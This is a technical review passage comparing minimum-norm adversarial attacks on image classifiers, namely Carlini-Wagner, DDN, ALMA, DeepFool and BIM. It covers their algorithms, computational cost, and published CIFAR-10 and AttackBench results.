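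The descent can still end in a poor local minimum, so Carlini and Wagner suggest random restarts here too. They draw the starting points from a ball around the original image whose radius is the distance of the closest adversarial example found so far.

### The L-infinity version

Replacing the squared L2 distance with the L-infinity distance works badly, because the L-infinity distance depends only on the largest change. Suppose two pixel values have changed by 0.50 and 0.49. The distance term penalizes only the 0.50 change, while the loss term can increase the 0.49 change. After the next step, the second change may be the larger one, and the descent can keep alternating between the two without making progress.

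Carlini and Wagner instead penalise every change larger than a threshold τ:

minimise c · g(x + δ) + Σ max(|δᵢ| − τ, 0), summing over all pixel values i.

The threshold τ starts at 1. If a round ends with every change below τ, the attack lowers τ by 10% and continues from the current solution. Otherwise it stops. The weight c starts very low and doubles after each failure. Bringing τ below 8/255 takes 33 reductions, but reusing the previous solution keeps the computation close to that of the L2 attack with one starting point. Because τ falls in steps of 10%, the final distance may be several per cent larger than necessary.

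### What the search costs

Each step needs one forward and one backward pass through the network. The comparison of losses used 20 values of c with 10,000 steps each, or 200,000 steps per image and target. The code's default of nine values reduces this to 90,000. With that default, attacking all nine wrong classes of a CIFAR-10 image and keeping the closest result would take 810,000 steps. Carlini and Wagner thought such running times acceptable for an attacker, since no attack took more than a few minutes per image. They estimated that their L2 and L-infinity attacks were typically 10 to 100 times slower than earlier ones, and about 10 times slower than BIM.

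The later *SuperDeepFool* (Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2023) reports an even larger difference, with 90,000 gradients per CIFAR-10 image for Carlini-Wagner and 14 for DeepFool. Most of those 90,000 appear to be unnecessary. *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* (Rony, Granger and colleagues, 2020) ran the attack on three CIFAR-10 networks with 10,000 steps per value of c and again with 1,000, and the median distance differed by at most 0.01. A fairer figure for Carlini-Wagner on CIFAR-10 is therefore about 9,000 gradients per image, still several hundred times as many as DeepFool uses.

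The *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* mentions another way to reduce computation, by fixing c and skipping the search. Rony and colleagues did this in their 2018 experiments with 100 steps per image, after tuning c and the step size for each dataset. The untargeted attack then failed on 0.2% of CIFAR-10 images. When they counted only the hardest target for each image, the targeted attack failed on 4.2%, whereas the full search always succeeded.

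Extra steps don't always raise the attack's success rate much. On an MNIST network trained for provable robustness, Rony, Granger and their co-authors got a success rate of 2.61% with 1,000 steps per value of c and 2.63% with 10,000. Another attack, DDN, reached 99.27% on the same network, so the low rates were due to a failed search and aren't evidence that the network is robust.

### DDN: adjusting the distance directly

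DDN, short for decoupled direction and norm, removes c altogether. Rony and colleagues designed it in 2018 to find small L2 perturbations quickly enough for use in training. Instead of adding a penalty for distance, it fixes the perturbation's length at each step and changes that length according to the label. The attack starts with δ = 0 and a length ε of 1, then repeats these steps:

1. Compute the gradient of the cross-entropy at the current image and rescale it to length α, the step size.
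2. Add the result to δ, which changes the perturbation's direction.
3. If the current image is misclassified, multiply ε by 1 − γ. If it isn't, multiply ε by 1 + γ.
4. Rescale the perturbation to length ε, add it to the original image and clip the pixel values to the range from 0 to 1.

Like Carlini-Wagner, DDN runs for its full number of steps and returns the closest misclassified image it found. Rony and colleagues set γ to 0.05 and gradually lowered α from 1 to 0.01. They chose γ so that 100 successes in a row would shrink ε from 1 to about 0.006, roughly the smallest change a stored image can hold.

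On the two-pixel classifier the gradient always points the same way, so only the length changes. The original image is correctly classified, so DDN sets the first length to 1.05. Every step after that succeeds, and the length falls by 5% each time until it reaches 0.2034 at step 33. The next length, 0.1932, is too short. DDN then lengthens the perturbation to 0.2029, which succeeds, and shortens it again. Each success and failure together multiply the length by 0.95 × 1.05 = 0.9975, so the successful lengths fall by 0.25% each time. By step 45 DDN has reached a best distance of 0.2004 without searching over c.

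Cross-entropy performed poorly in Carlini and Wagner's comparison, but DDN can use it. Step 1 rescales the gradient, so its original size doesn't matter, and the loss never has to be balanced against a distance term. Rescaling can't help if the gradient is exactly zero, so DDN can still run into the numerical problem that stops BIM on very confident networks.

On the same graphics card, Rony and colleagues attacked 1,000 CIFAR-10 images in 1,793 seconds with Carlini-Wagner and in 4.7 seconds with 100 steps of DDN. Their Carlini-Wagner runs used the early exit and averaged 36,009 gradients per image.

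Another way to avoid the search is to keep the penalty and adjust its weight during a single run. ALMA, which Rony, Granger and their co-authors introduced in 2020, raises the weight while the image is still correctly classified and lowers it once the label has changed. It also averages the weight over recent steps, because sudden jumps had led to larger perturbations.

Recent evaluations use both approaches. In 2026, Scionis and colleagues assembled a collection of minimum-norm attacks that includes DDN and ALMA but not Carlini-Wagner. They also added a version of Auto-PGD that, much like DDN, shrinks its budget after a success and expands it after a failure. The combination of L2 attacks they selected as most effective for a limited number of passes through the network included ALMA and the new Auto-PGD but not DDN.

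## DeepFool: stepping to the nearest class boundary

DeepFool estimates the distance to the decision boundary and tries to cover it in one step, whereas Carlini-Wagner and DDN reach the boundary through many small corrections. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) introduced the attack in *DeepFool*, before BIM or Carlini-Wagner existed. They wanted a quick estimate of the minimum distance that was accurate enough to compare networks. At the time, FGSM was fast but gave only a rough estimate, and the penalty method from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* was too slow for large datasets.

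### One step for a linear classifier

For a linear classifier with two classes and a score f(x) = w·x + b, the shortest way to the boundary is perpendicular to it. A move of length s directly against w lowers f by s‖w‖. A move of the same length at an angle to that direction lowers f by less, so it would have to be longer to reach the boundary. Setting s‖w‖ equal to f(x) gives the perturbation

r = −f(x) · w / ‖w‖².

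For the two-pixel classifier, where f = 1 and w = (3, 4), the step is r = −(3, 4)/25 = (−0.12, −0.16). This is the shortest L2 path found earlier, with a length of 0.2.

### Choosing among rival classes

With ten classes, the image has nine possible boundaries to cross. Let a be the class the network predicts for the original image. For every other class k, DeepFool computes the difference in logits and the difference in their gradients:

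fₖ = zₖ − zₐ and wₖ = ∇zₖ − ∇zₐ.

The distance to the boundary with class k is |fₖ| / ‖wₖ‖. DeepFool picks the class l for which this distance is smallest and takes the step

r = |fₗ| · wₗ / ‖wₗ‖².

The nearest class can have a lower logit than the runner-up. Suppose the two-pixel classifier has a third class, C, with the logit −5x₁ − 2x₂ + 3. At (0.5, 0.5) the logits are 1 for A, 0 for B and −0.5 for C. B is the runner-up, and its boundary is 0.2 away. The logit difference between A and C is larger, at 1.5, but its gradient, (8, 6), has length 10, so C's boundary is only 0.15 away. DeepFool therefore steps to (0.38, 0.41), where A and C both have a logit of 0.28. An attack that followed the gradient of the logit margin would step towards B.

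DeepFool tries to change the predicted label and never uses the true one, so it also perturbs images that the network already misclassifies. Wiyatno and colleagues point out that this might correct the mistake. An evaluation that counts such images as needing no perturbation has to set their distances to zero separately.

### Repeating the step in a network

In a neural network the gradients change from one image to another, so the distance formula is only an approximation. DeepFool therefore repeats the calculation:

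1. Compute all the logits and their gradients at the current image.
2. Estimate the distance to each rival class as if the network were linear.
3. Step to the nearest estimated boundary.
4. Stop if the predicted label has changed. Otherwise return to the first instruction.

The perturbation is the sum of all the steps. The nearest class can change between steps, so an image that first moves towards "truck" may end up classified as "ship".

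DeepFool is well suited to networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* explains that such a network is exactly linear within each of many small regions of the input space. A single step therefore reaches the nearest boundary when that boundary lies in the same region as the image. If the step leaves the region, the gradients change and DeepFool has to correct for them.

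Brau, Rossolini and colleagues (2022) report in *On the Minimal Adversarial Perturbation for Deep Neural Networks* that DeepFool takes 2CK forward and backward passes for C classes and K steps, with K usually about 3. That makes about 60 passes on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues reported an average of 14 gradients, which would be only 1.4 steps per image at ten gradients per step, so they may have counted differently. The CleverHans implementation lets users compare only the classes with the highest logits, which saves time on datasets with many classes, but its default of ten includes every class in CIFAR-10.

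DeepFool can use either logits or probabilities, but logits give much better steps. On the two-pixel classifier, the difference between the probabilities of A and B is 0.462 and its gradient has length 1.966, so the first step would be 0.235 instead of the 0.2 that logits give. The error grows quickly with the network's confidence. At a logit margin of 14, the step would be about 43,000 times too long. Multiplying all the logits by a constant changes fₖ and wₖ by the same factor and leaves the step the same, so the scaling that stops BIM on a very confident network does not affect DeepFool.

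The formulas also ignore the limits on pixel values. CleverHans clips the image to the range from 0 to 1 after each step, so the image can fall short of the boundary. If the two-pixel image starts at (0.97, 0.05), where f = 0.61, the first step would lower the second value to −0.048. Clipping sets it to 0 and leaves f at 0.19. After that, only the first value can fall, and each step removes 36% of the remaining f.

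### The L-infinity version

For L-infinity, DeepFool divides by the sum of the absolute values of wₖ instead of its Euclidean length. It chooses the class with the smallest |fₖ| / ‖wₖ‖₁, where ‖·‖₁ is that sum, and takes the step

r = (|fₗ| / ‖wₗ‖₁) · sign(wₗ).

Every pixel value with a nonzero gradient difference changes by the same amount, as in FGSM and BIM. BIM users must choose the step size, whereas DeepFool computes it from the logits. On the two-pixel classifier, one step lowers each value by 1/7, the L-infinity minimum found earlier.

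### Why DeepFool stops when the label changes

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues defined a classifier's robustness at an image as the length of the smallest perturbation that changes its label. This definition requires only that the label change, so pushing the image farther after that would just make the estimate larger. DeepFool also lacks the distance term that lets Carlini-Wagner shorten a perturbation after its first success.

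DeepFool's formula for several classes makes it necessary to stop once the image crosses the boundary. Before the crossing, fₗ is negative, and its absolute value gives the distance still to go. After the crossing, fₗ is positive, but the formula still uses its absolute value, so another step towards the same class would move the image further into that class. If the network were linear there, each extra step would double the distance past the boundary.

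Stopping at the first misclassification also keeps DeepFool fast enough to run repeatedly on many images. Mickisch, Assion and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, used it to estimate the average distance to the boundary after every epoch of training, on CIFAR-10 and two other datasets. They found that the distance tended to shrink during training, even while the test error was still falling. When DeepFool failed on an image, they added random noise to the image and tried again. They treated DeepFool's result as the distance to the boundary, although it is only an upper bound.

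DeepFool's stopping rule doesn't include a perturbation budget, but an experimenter can apply one afterwards. *Towards Quantum Enhanced Adversarial Robustness with Rydberg Reservoir Learning* (2025) runs DeepFool until the label changes, then shrinks any perturbation longer than the budget to fit it. This often undoes the misclassification. On the two-pixel classifier, for example, shrinking the perturbation to a budget of 0.15 leaves f at 0.25 and the label at A.

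### The overshoot factor

A step that lands exactly on the boundary ties two classes without causing a misclassification. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues therefore multiply the final perturbation by 1 + η, with an overshoot factor η of 0.02. On the two-pixel classifier, this lengthens the perturbation from 0.2 to 0.204 and lowers f from 0 to −0.02.

In a network, the steps can also approach the boundary without ever reaching it. Suppose the logit margin along the attack's path is (1 − s)² − 0.25, where s is the distance from the original image. The true boundary is at s = 0.5. The margin falls more and more slowly along the way, so each linear estimate is too short:

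| Step | Distance s | Margin | Margin after adding 2% to s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.375 | 0.141 | 0.131 |
| 2 | 0.4875 | 0.0127 | 0.0028 |
| 3 | 0.49985 | 0.00015 | −0.0098 |

With exact arithmetic, the margin in the third column would always stay positive, so the loop would never end. If the program tests the label after adding the overshoot, it stops at step 3 with a distance of 0.50985, about 2% more than necessary.

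CleverHans's documentation describes the overshoot as a termination criterion, but its code checks the label without the overshoot and lengthens the perturbation only after the loop ends. Within the loop, the code adds 0.00001 to the absolute value of every logit difference so that each step aims slightly past the boundary. By default, the loop stops after 50 steps even if the label has not changed.

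### Newton's method and the missing guarantee

DeepFool uses a form of Newton's method, which finds where a function equals zero by following its tangent to zero and repeating from that point. Newton's method is usually applied to as many equations as unknowns, but a two-class classifier of CIFAR-10 images gives one equation, f(x) = 0, with 3,072 unknowns. The linear approximation therefore has infinitely many solutions, and DeepFool takes the one closest to the current image.

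Mathematicians call this the normal flow algorithm. Walker and Watson (1990), in *Least-Change Secant Update Methods for Underdetermined Systems*, proved that it converges to a solution if the function is smooth enough and its value at the starting point is close enough to zero. They warned that a bad starting point may require changes to the step. For DeepFool, a starting point in a nearly flat region is bad because dividing by a tiny gradient gives a very large step.

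Abdollahpoorrostam, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues later gave a similar proof for DeepFool with two classes. They assumed that the gradient of f is never shorter than some ζ and changes by at most β per unit of distance, so |f| is at most βs²/2 after a step of length s. In the example above, β is 2 and the margin after each step is exactly the square of that step's length. The second step is 0.1125 long and leaves a margin of 0.0127. Because the bound depends on the square of the step length, a short step leaves very little to correct, which helps explain why DeepFool needs so few steps.

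The published proposition and its proof give different conditions for how close the image must be to the boundary. As long as the image stays where the assumptions hold, the bound on |f| implies that the next step is shorter than the last whenever s is less than 2ζ/β. ReLU networks don't strictly satisfy those assumptions because their gradients jump where two linear regions meet.

Neither proof shows that DeepFool finds the nearest boundary point. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues state that it is greedy and is not guaranteed to find the smallest perturbation, although they believe its results are good approximations. Greedy means that DeepFool takes the best step under the current linear estimate and does not later check whether another route would have been shorter.

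DeepFool can miss the nearest boundary point when the boundary is curved. Let u and v be the changes to two pixel values, and let f = 1 − 5u − 25v². At the original image, where u and v are both 0, a small change to v has almost no effect on f. DeepFool therefore changes only u and reaches the boundary at (0.2, 0), a distance of 0.2 from the original image. But the boundary also passes through (0.1, 0.141), which is only 0.173 away. DeepFool's perturbation is 15% too long even before the overshoot, and the algorithm cannot detect this.

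### The three attacks on the two-pixel classifier

The table compares all three attacks on the same image. The Carlini-Wagner row uses the run with c = 10 from the previous section, and both DeepFool rows include the overshoot.

| Attack | Final image | f | L2 distance | L-infinity distance | Steps to this image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIM, budget 0.2 | (0.300, 0.300) | −0.40 | 0.283 | 0.200 | 4 |
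| Carlini-Wagner, L2 | (0.379, 0.339) | −0.007 | 0.201 | 0.161 | 46 |
| DeepFool, L2 | (0.378, 0.337) | −0.02 | 0.204 | 0.163 | 1 |
| DeepFool, L-infinity | (0.354, 0.354) | −0.02 | 0.206 | 0.146 | 1 |

The DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner perturbations differ by no more than about 1% in L2 norm because the boundary is straight. Both attacks always move directly against (3, 4), so DeepFool's first estimate is exact. The 45 extra Carlini-Wagner steps shrink the perturbation by only 0.0026, which is less than DeepFool's overshoot adds. BIM's perturbation is larger because it used its whole budget.

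### The original CIFAR-10 results

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested DeepFool on two CIFAR-10 networks, a three-layer LeNet (an early kind of convolutional network) and the more accurate Network in Network (NIN). They divided the L2 length of each perturbation by the L2 length of its image, then averaged over the test set. A result of 0.023 means that perturbations were, on average, 2.3% as long as their images. They compared DeepFool with FGSM and the earlier penalty method.

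| | NIN | LeNet |
|---|---|---|
| Test error without an attack | 11.5% | 22.6% |
| Relative L2 perturbation, DeepFool | 0.023 | 0.030 |
| Relative L2 perturbation, penalty method | 0.024 | 0.039 |
| Relative L2 perturbation, FGSM | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| Relative L-infinity perturbation, DeepFool | 0.008 | 0.015 |
| Relative L-infinity perturbation, FGSM | 0.024 | 0.028 |
| Time per image, DeepFool | 1.1 s | 0.22 s |
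| Time per image, penalty method | over 50 s | over 7 s |
| Time per image, FGSM | 0.18 s | 0.05 s |

DeepFool typically changed the label in fewer than three steps. It found slightly smaller perturbations than the penalty method on NIN and clearly smaller ones on LeNet, in a small fraction of the time. This is the paper's most informative comparison because both methods search for the smallest L2 perturbation of each image.

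Comparing DeepFool with FGSM under L2 exaggerates DeepFool's advantage, because FGSM changes nearly every pixel value by the same amount, which makes its L2 perturbations larger than necessary. They were 5.2 times as large as DeepFool's on NIN and 4.3 times as large on LeNet. Under L-infinity, the distance FGSM is designed for, these ratios fall to 3.0 and 1.9.

Part of the remaining gap comes from how the experimenters chose FGSM's budget. They used the smallest ε that made a network misclassify 90% of the images, because on some datasets FGSM could not reach 100% at any ε. Every image received that ε, even if it needed much less. Suppose ten images have minimum distances of 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 0.10. A perfect fixed-budget attack would need ε = 0.09 to succeed on nine of them, while the average minimum distance is 0.055. Its perturbations would be 1.6 times as large as that average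 solely because every image received the same ε.

The relative figures are also hard to convert into distances on the scale from 0 to 1. If FGSM used the same ε for both measurements on NIN, its results imply that a typical image's length (L2 norm) was about 11 times its largest value (55.4 × 0.024 ÷ 0.12). For a photograph with pixel values between 0 and 1 and an average of 0.5, that ratio would be at least 27.7. The networks therefore probably received preprocessed images, and multiplying 0.023 by the length of an ordinary CIFAR-10 image would give the wrong distance.

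## Success rates and perturbation sizes on the same CIFAR-10 networks

Success rates and distances are comparable only if the attacks ran on the same network and the same images. The table below collects CIFAR-10 results that meet this condition for at least two of the three attacks. Carlini and Wagner compared their own attacks with DeepFool in L2 and with BIM in L-infinity. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) repeated the L2 comparison on a network of the same design. Rony and colleagues ran Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool as baselines for their DDN attack, and Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues did the same for SuperDeepFool. *Feature Squeezing* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017) reported results for all three attacks on one network. Percentages in the table are success rates.

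| Paper and network | Statistic | BIM | Carlini-Wagner | DeepFool | Implementations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner, small network, easiest target | Mean L2 | – | 0.17 (100%) | 0.85 (100%) | All their own |
| Same, easiest target | Mean L-infinity | 0.0078 (100%) | 0.0092 (100%) | – | All their own |
| Same, random target | Mean L-infinity | 0.014 (100%) | 0.013 (100%) | – | All their own |
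| Same, hardest target | Mean L-infinity | 0.023 (100%) | 0.019 (100%) | – | All their own |
| Brendel and colleagues, small network | Median L2 | – | 0.152 | 0.133 | Original Carlini-Wagner code, Foolbox DeepFool |
| Rony and colleagues, small network | Mean L2 | – | 0.154 (100%) | 0.180 (99.7%) | Carlini-Wagner ported to PyTorch, Foolbox DeepFool |
| Same | Median L2 | – | 0.145 | 0.150 | Same |
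| Rony and colleagues, WRN-28-10 | Mean L2 | – | 0.134 (100%) | 0.509 (99.3%) | Same |
| Same | Median L2 | – | 0.127 | 0.424 | Same |
| Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues, WRN-28-10 | Median L2 | – | 0.12 (100%) | 0.26 (100%) | Carlini-Wagner with Rony and colleagues' settings |
| Xu and colleagues, DenseNet | L2, presumably mean | 0.368 (92%) | 0.288 (100%) | 0.235 (98%) | CleverHans BIM, original code for the others |
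| Same | L-infinity, presumably mean | 0.008 (92%) | 0.012 (100%) | 0.028 (98%) | Same |

For BIM, Carlini and Wagner searched for the smallest perturbation budget that worked on each image, while Xu and colleagues apparently used 2/255 for every image.

The small network has four convolutional and two fully connected layers. Carlini and Wagner took the design from earlier work on defensive distillation. Their version classified 80% of test images correctly, while the best networks at the time reached 95%, so results on it are now mostly of historical interest. WRN-28-10, a Wide ResNet with 28 layers and an accuracy of about 95%, was still the undefended baseline in AttackBench in 2024.

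### DeepFool's disputed distance

In Carlini and Wagner's test, DeepFool's average perturbation was five times as large as their own attack's. Brendel and colleagues found the opposite on the same network design, where DeepFool's median L2 distance was 12% smaller than Carlini-Wagner's. They reported the mean squared change across each image's 3,072 values, with medians of 5.8 × 10⁻⁶ for DeepFool and 7.5 × 10⁻⁶ for Carlini-Wagner. Multiplying these medians by 3,072 and taking the square root gives the L2 distances in the table. This conversion works for a median because square roots keep the images in the same order, but it would not work for a mean.

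The disagreement is due to one number, Carlini and Wagner's figure of 0.85 for DeepFool. On this design, Carlini-Wagner's typical distance lies between 0.145 and 0.17 in all three papers that tested it, whether they report means or medians. DeepFool's typical distance lies between 0.133 and 0.18 in the results of Brendel and colleagues and Rony and colleagues, and Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues report a median of 0.15.

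The factor of five might come from comparing a mean with a median, since a few very long perturbations raise a mean much more than a median. Rony and colleagues report both for the same run, and DeepFool's perturbations are 16% longer than Carlini-Wagner's by the mean and 3% longer by the median. That difference is far too small to explain a factor of five, but it would be larger if DeepFool had produced very long perturbations on some of Carlini and Wagner's images. With distances of 0.15 on 90% of the images and 7.15 on the rest, the mean would be 0.85 and the median 0.15.

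Images that the network already misclassifies matter less. Carlini and Wagner point out that these images, a fifth of the total at 80% accuracy, need no change in the easiest-target test. DeepFool still perturbs them. If Carlini and Wagner did not set those distances to zero, doing so would lower DeepFool's figure from 0.85 to about 0.68, still four times their own result.

Their own attack also had an advantage, because they ran it against all nine wrong classes and kept the closest result. This probably made little difference, since Rony and colleagues got a mean perturbation of 0.154 from a single untargeted attack on their copy of the network.

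DeepFool's small lead in Brendel and colleagues' results is easier to explain, because Carlini-Wagner had not found the shortest perturbations there and DeepFool could therefore find shorter ones. Brendel and colleagues ran the original code at its default settings. They also ran their own Boundary Attack, which starts from random noise that the network already misclassifies and moves towards the original image, using only the predicted labels. The Boundary Attack reached a median of 0.131, so Carlini-Wagner's median was at least 16% above that of the shortest possible perturbations. Rony and colleagues found a similar gap on their copy, where 1,000 steps of DDN gave a median 9% below Carlini-Wagner's.

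The remaining possible explanation is a difference in implementation. Carlini and Wagner wrote their own version of DeepFool, while Brendel and colleagues and Rony and colleagues used Foolbox's. Carlini and Wagner's version seems to have used probabilities instead of logits, since they write elsewhere in their paper that DeepFool fails on a defensively distilled network because the gradient of the softmax output is almost always zero. On an ordinary network, the oversized steps from using probabilities could produce a few enormous perturbations that make the mean misleading.

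Their MNIST results fit this explanation less well. DeepFool's mean distance was 2.11 there, close to the 1.97 that Rony and colleagues obtained with Foolbox, although a network with 99.5% accuracy should be confident on most images. (Foolbox's DeepFool failed on a quarter of the MNIST images, and the 1.97 leaves those out.)

None of the papers establishes the cause. The other three agree on DeepFool's distance to within a few hundredths, so the 0.85 probably comes from a faulty implementation and should not count as evidence about the algorithm. On this small network, DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner find perturbations of similar length.

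### A larger gap on Wide ResNets

DeepFool's perturbations are clearly longer on WRN-28-10. The table compares median L2 distances from two papers. The gradient counts are from Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues. Their attack, SuperDeepFool, runs DeepFool until the label changes, corrects the direction of the perturbation, and repeats if necessary.

| Attack | Rony and colleagues | Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues | Gradients per image |
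|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 0.424 | 0.26 | 14 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.127 | 0.12 | 90,000 |
| DDN | 0.137 | 0.13 | 100 |
| ALMA | – | 0.10 | 100 |
| SuperDeepFool | – | 0.09 | 25 |

DeepFool's median perturbation is 3.3 times the size of Carlini-Wagner's in the first set of results and 2.2 times in the second. SuperDeepFool's median is about a quarter smaller than Carlini-Wagner's, and the attack uses a tiny fraction of the computation. Carlini-Wagner therefore no longer gives a good estimate of the minimum perturbation size, although many papers have used it for that purpose.

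The two papers agree to within about 6% on Carlini-Wagner and DDN but differ by a factor of 1.6 on DeepFool. They used different trained copies of the network, which may account for part of this difference. In another test in the same paper, Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues report 0.19 rather than 0.26 for DeepFool on a normally trained WRN-28-10. Different copies can't easily account for that gap, and they don't explain it. DeepFool's result on this architecture is therefore uncertain by a factor of about two, while results for the slower attacks are much more consistent.

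Training for robustness narrows the relative gap between the two attacks' perturbation sizes. On a Wide ResNet that Mądry and colleagues had trained on adversarial examples, Rony and colleagues measured a median perturbation of 0.96 for DeepFool and 0.61 for Carlini-Wagner, a ratio of 1.6. On their own network, trained with DDN, the medians were 1.12 and 0.83, a ratio of 1.35. DeepFool's success rate on the Mądry network fell to 95.6%, the lowest in their CIFAR-10 tests, while Carlini-Wagner always succeeded.

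The ratio of DeepFool's median perturbation size to Carlini-Wagner's ranges from 0.88 to 3.3 depending on the network. A statement such as "DeepFool's perturbations are twice as long" therefore means little without the network's name.

### BIM and Carlini-Wagner in L-infinity

In Carlini and Wagner's CIFAR-10 results, BIM needed an average L-infinity change of 0.0078 with the easiest target for each image, while their attack needed 0.0092. Their attack needed the smaller change for harder targets. The easiest-target result is an exception to their statement that their attacks found closer adversarial examples than earlier attacks for every distance and dataset.

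BIM and Carlini-Wagner both succeeded every time. In brightness levels of 1/255, the average perturbation was 2.0 for BIM and 2.3 for Carlini-Wagner with the easiest target, 3.6 and 3.3 with a random one, and 5.9 and 4.8 with the hardest.

Comparing BIM with FGSM, which takes only one step, shows how much the extra steps help. With the easiest target class, FGSM succeeded on 99% of images at an average distance of 0.015, about twice BIM's. It succeeded on 51% with a random target and only 1% with the hardest, even though Carlini and Wagner tried many perturbation budgets for each image.

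The easiest-target result is the closest of the three to an ordinary untargeted attack. In that case, BIM with a search over budgets was slightly better than the L-infinity version of Carlini-Wagner.

### All three attacks on one DenseNet

Xu and colleagues generated adversarial examples to test a detector, not to rank the attacks. They used the first 100 test images that a DenseNet with 94.84% accuracy classified correctly, and adjusted each attack where possible to produce confident misclassifications. With so few images, BIM's 92% success rate reflects eight failures and DeepFool's 98% reflects two.

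BIM succeeded 92% of the time within a perturbation budget of about 0.008. Carlini-Wagner, with no limit on perturbation size, succeeded 100% of the time in L-infinity, with an average change of 0.012. Its success rate might well have been lower than BIM's if only examples within BIM's budget had counted. Carlini-Wagner also had to make the network predict a chosen class, while BIM and DeepFool could produce any wrong class.

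The same difference affects the L2 results, where DeepFool's distance of 0.235 looks better than Carlini-Wagner's 0.288. Carlini-Wagner had to reach the next class in CIFAR-10's numbering, regardless of how close its boundary was. When Xu and colleagues chose the least likely class instead, the distance rose to 0.358. In Rony and colleagues' tests on the small network, Carlini-Wagner needed an average of 0.280 to reach a given class and 0.154 to reach any wrong class. If the ratio were the same on the DenseNet, an untargeted Carlini-Wagner attack would need about 0.16, well below DeepFool's distance. The high-confidence requirement also lengthened Carlini-Wagner's perturbations on the DenseNet.

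BIM and DeepFool are easier to compare here because both were untargeted. Each did better on the distance it was designed for. BIM's perturbations were 57% longer than DeepFool's in L2, while DeepFool's largest pixel change was 3.5 times BIM's. This is expected from the geometry, and it is weak evidence of which algorithm searches better.

BIM took 0.2 seconds per image and DeepFool took 0.4, while Carlini-Wagner took 10.4 seconds in L2 and 225 seconds in L-infinity.

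### Scoring the whole robustness curve

Cinà and colleagues designed AttackBench to remove many of these differences. They ran more than a hundred untargeted attack implementations on five CIFAR-10 networks, using the whole test set. The networks were the undefended WRN-28-10, one with a certified defence, two trained on adversarial examples, and one whose defence obscures the gradients.

Each attack could use at most 2,000 forward and backward passes in total per image, enough for about 1,000 ordinary gradient steps. Most Carlini-Wagner implementations take far more steps by default, so Cinà and colleagues shortened them to fit.

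BIM was run ten times per image at different budgets, with about 100 steps per run. The first budget was 1 in L2 or 1/255 in L-infinity. It was doubled after a failure or halved after a success until there was a range for a binary search.

The attack optimality index measures how close an attack's robustness curve comes to a reference curve, which uses the smallest distance in the whole pool for each image:

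index = (ρε₀ − A) / (ρε₀ − A*).

Here ρ is the network's accuracy without an attack, and ε₀ is the smallest budget at which the reference curve reaches zero. A is the area under the attack's robustness curve from 0 to ε₀, and A* is the same area for the reference curve. An attack scores 1 if it matches the reference on every image and 0 if it finds no adversarial examples within ε₀, because its curve then stays flat at ρ and A = ρε₀.

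The area A is the average distance over all test images, with every failure and every distance above ε₀ counted as ε₀. If the smallest distances in the pool are those of the five images in the first section (0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.7), then ρ is 0.8, ε₀ is 0.7, their product is 0.56 and A* is 0.28. If another attack finds distances of 0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 and 1.0, the last counts as 0.7 and A is 0.34. Its index is (0.56 − 0.34) / (0.56 − 0.28), or 0.79.

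An attack can have a fairly high index even if its perturbations are long, because the hardest image in the test set determines ε₀. Suppose ρ is 0.95, ε₀ is 0.6 and the smallest distances average 0.12. An attack whose distances average 0.24, twice as much, still scores 0.73. The index is therefore better for ranking attacks than for judging how much longer one attack's perturbations are than another's.

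A few of the published scores are inconsistent with the index's definition. On the undefended network, Torchattacks' Auto-PGD had a success rate of 5.2%, about the share of images the network misclassifies without an attack. Its index should be close to 0, but Cinà and colleagues list 0.66. The clearest discrepancies involve very low success rates, so they matter less for the three attacks compared here.

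### The same attack in different libraries

The next table gives AttackBench's results for BIM, Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool. The success rates, pass counts and first index are for the undefended WRN-28-10, and the last column is the index averaged over all five networks. AdvLib is Adversarial Library, another collection of attack code.

| Distance | Attack | Library | Success rate | Passes used | Index, undefended | Index, five networks |
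|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | BIM | Foolbox | 100% | 1,990 | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| L2 | BIM | ART | 93.0% | 1,601 | 0.34 | 0.23 |
| L2 | Carlini-Wagner | AdvLib | 100% | 1,998 | 0.96 | 0.82 |
| L2 | Carlini-Wagner | Foolbox | 100% | 1,560 | 0.96 | 0.79 |
| L2 | Carlini-Wagner | CleverHans | 100% | 2,000 | 0.96 | 0.78 |
| L2 | Carlini-Wagner | ART | 99.5% | 1,999 | 0.85 | 0.69 |
| L2 | Carlini-Wagner | Torchattacks | 100% | 402 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
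| L2 | DeepFool | Foolbox | 100% | 161 | 0.67 | 0.41 |
| L2 | DeepFool | Original code | 96.3% | 28 | 0.67 | 0.41 |
| L2 | DeepFool | ART | 78.1% | 2,000 | 0.48 | 0.32 |
| L-infinity | BIM | Foolbox | 100% | 1,990 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| L-infinity | Carlini-Wagner | AdvLib | 100% | 1,514 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| L-infinity | Carlini-Wagner | ART | 100% | 1,997 | 0.42 | 0.62 |
| L-infinity | DeepFool | Foolbox | 100% | 95 | 0.67 | 0.47 |

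With a good implementation of each attack, BIM and Carlini-Wagner perform almost equally in L2 on the undefended network, and DeepFool does much worse. BIM's strong result depends on the search over budgets, which turns it into a minimum-norm attack. Carlini-Wagner scores 0.96 with about 1,000 steps in total, so its usual 90,000 steps could improve the score only slightly. ALMA and a targeted version of Auto-PGD had the best L2 score on this network, 0.99.

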